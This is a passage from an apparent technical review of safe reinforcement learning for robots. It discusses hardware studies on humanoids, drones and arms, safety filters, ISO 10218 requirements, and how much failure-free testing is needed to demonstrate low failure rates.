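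Even with a complete record of the test runs, researchers can learn little about very rare failures. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious collision per run, the chance of seeing at least one in 300 test runs is 0.03 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is no higher than one in a million, researchers would need about three million runs without a collision. At 1,000 steps each, those runs would take 300 times as many steps as Belouadah and colleagues used to train each agent.

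### What a fair test would report

A fair test would train every method at several cost limits, including zero, and plot the return against the cost actually reached, to show how much return is lost under a stricter limit. Hazra et al. and Belouadah et al. both varied the limit in small side experiments, so this is practical. For reference, the plot would also need an agent trained without a limit until its return stopped rising, and a simple safe policy such as standing still. The test should use more than one algorithm for each objective and put the same effort into tuning each algorithm.

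For each seed, researchers should publish the share of test runs without a violation, the worst run and the longest sequence of unsafe steps. They should also give the number of test runs for each seed and the highest failure rate consistent with the results. The count of training violations should include those that occurred while training a filter, a fallback policy or a safety value. The same table should list any model or safe policy that a method received in advance.

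To study rare failures, researchers can start some test runs in difficult positions, for example with a gremlin already on a collision course. This produces more failures per run and quickly exposes a weak policy. To calculate the risk per trip, researchers also need to know how often the robot gets into such positions, which they can't learn from a simulator with invented layouts.

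## What has been shown on physical robots

A simulator only approximates friction, motor delays, sensor noise and the impact of a foot on the ground, so a policy that stays within safety limits in simulation may break them on a real machine. In most recent hardware studies, researchers train the policy in simulation and run it unchanged on the robot. These studies can show whether the finished policy is safe, but not whether the robot could have learned it safely in the real world.

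### A humanoid and a drone with a limit on failure

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They maximized discounted reward subject to a constraint on cumulative cost, which they derived from a limit on the probability of failure.

| Task | Limits at every step | Runs that may contain a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, sideways tilt up to 20°, forward or backward tilt up to 29°, weight over the feet | 10% |
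| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 10% |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% |

Each run lasted ten seconds, with the humanoid making 50 decisions a second and the drone 100. The drone had to reach a hover target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others flew straight at the drone. All policies were trained in simulation. Training for just the squatting task took about 590 million steps, or 137 days of simulated movement, and included random pushes and sensor errors to prepare the policy for the real robot.

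In simulation, the method produced far fewer violations than ordinary PPO on the walking task, with a similar final reward. On the squatting task, it beat Constrained Policy Optimization on both reward and safety. Mestres and colleagues then ran their policies on the real machines without further training, and report that the drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena. But they don't report the number of hardware runs or failures. The violation rates in their graphs all come from simulated training with five random seeds.

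Twenty-nine consecutive runs without a violation would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the humanoid's failure rate was below 10 per cent. They would have taken less than five minutes of movement. The drone would have needed 59 such runs to show that its failure rate was below its 5 per cent limit.

The theory cannot fill this gap, because the experiments do not meet its conditions. Mestres and colleagues list the differences themselves:

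- Each update used fewer simulated runs than the theorem requires.
- The updates did not satisfy the theorem's limit on step size.
- The estimates of reward and cost were biased, partly because neural networks supplied them, and no tight bound on the bias is known.
- The height limit for crawling fell from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, while the analysis assumes a fixed limit.

The experiment used far fewer runs than required. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 adjustable parameters. If no component of the estimated gradient exceeds 1, a single update needs about 540 million independent runs to keep the sampling error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and added up their costs over 24-step stretches of about half a second each.

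Discounting also weakens the safety guarantees. All four tasks used γ = 0.99 without the tighter budget needed to restore the intended limit. The paper's formula then gives upper bounds on the probability of failure of about 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone. Both exceed 1, so neither guarantees anything. Mestres and colleagues used the discount because it worked better in practice, and they describe their guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed. Even a tight guarantee would apply only to the simulator, because the theorem doesn't limit how much the real robot can differ from it.

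### Predicting a fall on the real machine

Chen, Li and colleagues tested λ-reachability, their method for learning a safety value from longer stretches of experience, in simulation and on a real G1 robot. They trained the walking policy and the safety value in simulation. On hardware, they pushed the robot or threw balls at it and compared the safety value's predictions with what happened. The safety value did not influence the robot's actions, so the hardware experiment tested it only as a warning system.

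The table shows the share of states leading to a violation that each method wrongly classed as safe.

| | Balance, simulated | Balance, real | Collision, simulated | Collision, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-reachability, λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 30.5% |
| One-step discounted learning | 49.3% | 45.2% | 60.5% | 72.2% |
| Network trained directly on outcomes | 0.1% | 19.9% | 2.1% | 23.2% |

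λ-reachability kept its advantage over one-step learning on the real robot, but lost most of its accuracy. The last row suggests that the safety equation was not the main cause. That network learned from recorded outcomes without any such equation, and its errors on the balance task rose just as much. Chen, Li and colleagues suspect the robot's noisy sensors. Long predictions depend on a predictable future, which real sensor data seldom allow. With λ = 0.5, which gives an average look-ahead of two steps, the method missed 18.8 per cent of the real balance failures, slightly fewer than with a look-ahead of a hundred steps. In simulation the short look-ahead had been far worse, at 31.9 per cent.

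The two settings are not exactly comparable. The simulated robot had 37 joints, while the real one had 29 and used a separately trained policy. On hardware, only too much tilt counted as a loss of balance, while in simulation a body that was too low also counted. The real robot had no contact sensors to detect hits, so a ball within 30 centimetres counted as a hit. The drop from near-perfect to one error in five is still large enough to matter for a safety filter that relies on such a value, since the filter would often step in late.

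### Filters on walking robots

Zhang, Singh and colleagues used their learned filter, FAITH, to control a real G1 robot with 29 joints. They trained the task policy in simulation to maximise an ordinary reward, with its actions passing through the filter. In the hardware test, boxes marked the protected area, and the robot regained its balance after a light push without touching them. The robot's laser scanner updated ten times a second while its controller made 50 decisions a second, so it sometimes acted on readings a tenth of a second old. A person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 16 centimetres in that time. They call these demonstrations qualitative, do not report failure rates on hardware, and did not measure the effect of scanner noise or delays.

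Other filters control less of the robot. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) moves a reachability filter from simulation to a Unitree G1, where it changes only the commanded walking speed, direction and turning rate. Unitree's controller still moves the joints, so the filter can steer the robot away from an obstacle but cannot choose the movements that would prevent a fall. *SHIELD* (2025) tests another filter on the G1. A test with fixed obstacles counted as a success if the robot walked past them without touching any. In tests around people, a user held the joystick for safety reasons and either steered the robot straight at them or let it stand until somebody came too close.

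Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, provide something rarer, a count of violations on a real humanoid. At each control step, their filter finds the joint accelerations that stay closest to the policy's command while respecting limits on joint position, speed and torque, and preventing the robot's limbs from hitting each other. For a joint's speed limit, the rule is

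acceleration ≤ λ · (speed limit − current speed)

Here λ sets how hard a joint may accelerate near its speed limit. If the limit is 10 radians per second, the joint is turning at 9 radians per second, and λ is 20 per second, the joint may accelerate by at most 20 radians per second squared.

The filter was tested on a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. The robot's policy had been trained with a safety method that ends simulated runs at random after violations, which discourages violations without forbidding them. On the real robot, the policy alone broke the robot's limits 10.04 times a second. Adding the filter reduced that to 0.80, a drop of 92 per cent, without retraining. In simulation, the filtered robot had no violations.

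The filter calculates torques from a model of the robot, including an estimate of outside forces. The H1 has no force sensors, so the estimate lags when a foot strikes the ground. If the resulting error in acceleration is at most e, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by up to e/λ. For example, if e is 10 radians per second squared and λ is 20, the joint can exceed its limit by up to 0.5 radians per second. This bound holds only while the filter can find an acceleration that satisfies every constraint.

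A rate of 0.80 violations a second is 2,880 an hour, but these are breaches of joint limits, not accidents. Some of the limits protect the robot itself. Under fast walking commands, the filter kept the H1 operating longer because it prevented breaches that would have triggered a shutdown. On a Kinova arm with seven joints, the same filter eliminated violations. The arm has a fixed base and doesn't walk, which probably makes the forces on it easier to predict.

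*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also combines reinforcement learning with a model-based controller, this time on a six-legged robot. The controller treats some limits as strict and others as preferences, and deals with problems such as colliding joints, excessive torque and slipping feet. After training, the robot walked on snow-covered slopes and stairs. Engineers can add or change constraints when they deploy the policy, which helps when the real robot differs from the simulated one.

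*CBF-RL* (2025) takes a different approach to noisy sensors, which can make a filter misjudge the robot's position and correct the wrong actions. It uses a filter and a safety reward during training to make the policy itself cautious, so that the policy can then run without the filter. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, no simulated drone run was safe once the filter was removed. The extra safety reward may explain the difference, because a filter alone gives the agent little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. The drone's filter did have a strict guarantee, but for a known model with ten state variables, far fewer than the 58 joint positions and speeds of a humanoid with 29 joints, even before counting the motion of its body.

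### Arms that work close to people

Some tasks require contact, so their safety limits can't forbid all touching. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a UR3e arm to pick small objects from a person's open palm without pressing too hard. The objective was a discounted reward (γ = 0.99) with terms for reaching the object, smooth movement and contact force. They trained the arm entirely in simulation, with a flat 0.5-kilogram plate in place of the hand.

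Apart from smaller terms, the final version of the reward gives 500 points for contact, plus 2 × (50 − force in newtons). A gentle touch at 10 newtons earns 580 points. A blow of 80 newtons earns 440, which is still far more than the agent gets for never reaching the hand. The force term cancels the contact bonus only at 300 newtons, six times the limit.

The agent still learned to be gentle. When rewarded only for reaching, the simulated arm exceeded 50 newtons in 52 per cent of runs. Adding a force term reduced that to 13 per cent, and the full reward reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The simulated arm also succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and 33 per cent for Constrained Policy Optimization, both constrained methods. The reward needed some tuning, because doubling only the force term had made the arm too cautious.

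On the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.3 joules. For a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, this caps the speed at 0.80 m/s. They say the energy cap guarantees that the force stays under 50 newtons, but the force also depends on how far the hand and gripper give way. Absorbing 0.3 joules over 6 millimetres takes an average force of 50 newtons, and absorbing it over 3 millimetres takes 100.

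The measured forces were much lower, staying below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers with 12 participants. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.83 per cent of such handovers exceed the limit. They were probably not fully independent, because each person did about 30 of them. The result is good evidence that forces stay low when a cautious arm does a narrow task, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to the reward and how much to the filter.

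Keeping an arm away from people is an older problem, and engineers can solve it without learning. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, start from an industrial rule called speed and separation monitoring. The robot may move towards a person only as fast as still allows it to stop at a set distance, even if the person keeps walking towards it. The highest permitted speed is

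v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − h

where h is the person's walking speed, a is the robot's braking rate, T is its reaction time, d is the present distance and C is the distance that must remain. Parma and colleagues use 1.6 m/s for h, 2.5 m/s² for a, 0.15 seconds for T and 0.25 metres for C. At a distance of 2 metres the arm may move at 1.41 m/s, at 1 metre at 0.56 m/s, and at 0.49 metres it must stand still. As with the viability kernel, the rule asks whether the robot can still stop in time, and no amount of productivity can offset a breach.

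A strict safety rule can greatly slow a robot's work if the rule's assumptions are too pessimistic. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds based on recordings of people, an arm following a rule that assumed a constant walking speed ran at 15 per cent of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its task. Parma and colleagues replaced the constant speed with a prediction based on the person's measured acceleration. With this prediction, a simple filter allowed 994 laps, but the arm strayed far from its path to avoid people. A second controller, which could also slow the arm along its path, reduced the average deviation by 63 per cent. In trials on a real UR10e arm, the arm deviated about half as far with the second controller as with the simple filter. If the second controller finds no action that meets all its constraints, it brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow.

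### Learning on the robot itself

A few studies trained the robot directly on hardware, including those by Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues, which both used remote-controlled race cars. Both methods limit an expected cost and need a safe starting policy and resets.

ATACOM limits the states an agent can enter instead of limiting expected costs. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method lets the agent act only in directions that respect the constraints, and that researchers have used it to fine-tune an air hockey policy on a real arm. It needs only simple matrix operations, but the restriction slows exploration, especially early in training. A small car and an air hockey arm are sensible places to start because a mistake does little damage, but results from them are weaker evidence about a humanoid, which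 can break in a single fall.

### What an industrial safety standard requires

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which appeared in a new edition in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* summarises the changes and reports that the EU formally recognised the European version under its machinery law in September 2026. Among other things, the standard requires:

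- a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to at most 250 millimetres per second
- limits on force and pressure where a robot may touch a person, with separate treatment of contact that clamps a body part and contact that only pushes it away
- a stated level of reliability for each safety function, such as the function that stops the robot when a person enters its area.

With the braking rate and reaction time from the UR10e example, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second stops within 5 centimetres.

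The default reliability for both the protective stop and reduced speed is "performance level d" or "safety integrity level 2". ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by a member of the standard's committee, says this means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The previous edition required a redundant design by default. The committee dropped that requirement and agreed on a figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, roughly what redundant designs used to achieve. Designers can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment, and very weak robots face lower requirements.

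These numbers limit the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures of the safety function, such as a stop circuit that does not respond when it should. They do not limit the rate of accidents. A learned policy may make a bad decision every minute without affecting the numbers, as long as an independent function stops the robot each time. If the learned policy or filter is itself the safety function, its mistakes count toward the numbers.

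The standard also does not apply to every robot. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part on the robot itself excludes medical and healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore does not cover the hospital supply robot, but the standard is still a useful reference for a machine that works near people.

### From failures per hour to failures per decision

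A robot that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 an hour. One dangerous failure per million hours is therefore an average of one per 180 billion decisions, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹² per decision.

Demonstrating such a rate by testing alone would require running the robot for a very long time. If failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−rt). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5 per cent, so the robot must run for at least about 3/r hours without a failure.

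| Dangerous failures per hour | Average per decision | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 3 million hours (342 years) |
| 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 6.8 million hours (771 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |

One failure during the test would raise the first figure to about 4.7 million hours. If each of the 360 handovers with the UR3e arm took a full minute, the experiment lasted six hours. From six hours without a failure, we can conclude only that the failure rate is below about one every two hours.

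A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect three million hours in about four months. All of them would have to run the same policy in the conditions where it will be deployed, and every retraining would restart the count. If the policy were dangerous, the test would endanger the people around the robots. Simulated hours are cheaper, but the λ-reachability results show that a simulated error rate can be far from the real one.

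Engineers who build conventional safety functions avoid most of this testing by calculating the failure rate from the known reliability of the parts. The committee member's article gives the example of a single-channel design with a rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its parts run for an average of 62 years before a dangerous failure, and its diagnostics detect 90 per cent of such failures. No comparable figures exist for a neural network's errors, because a network doesn't wear out. If it gives a wrong output in a certain situation, it will tend to do so every time, so the failure rate depends on how often that situation occurs. According to the article, design errors are also a greater concern than random hardware faults in complex technology generally.

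An engineer can therefore leave the task to the learned policy and let a simpler, independently rated function slow or stop the machine. This suits an arm or a wheeled robot, which is usually safe when it stands still. A walking humanoid that cuts its motors in mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone, so its safety function has to keep it balanced while it stops. Balancing is the kind of task that led engineers to use learning, and a function that has to do it is much harder to rate.
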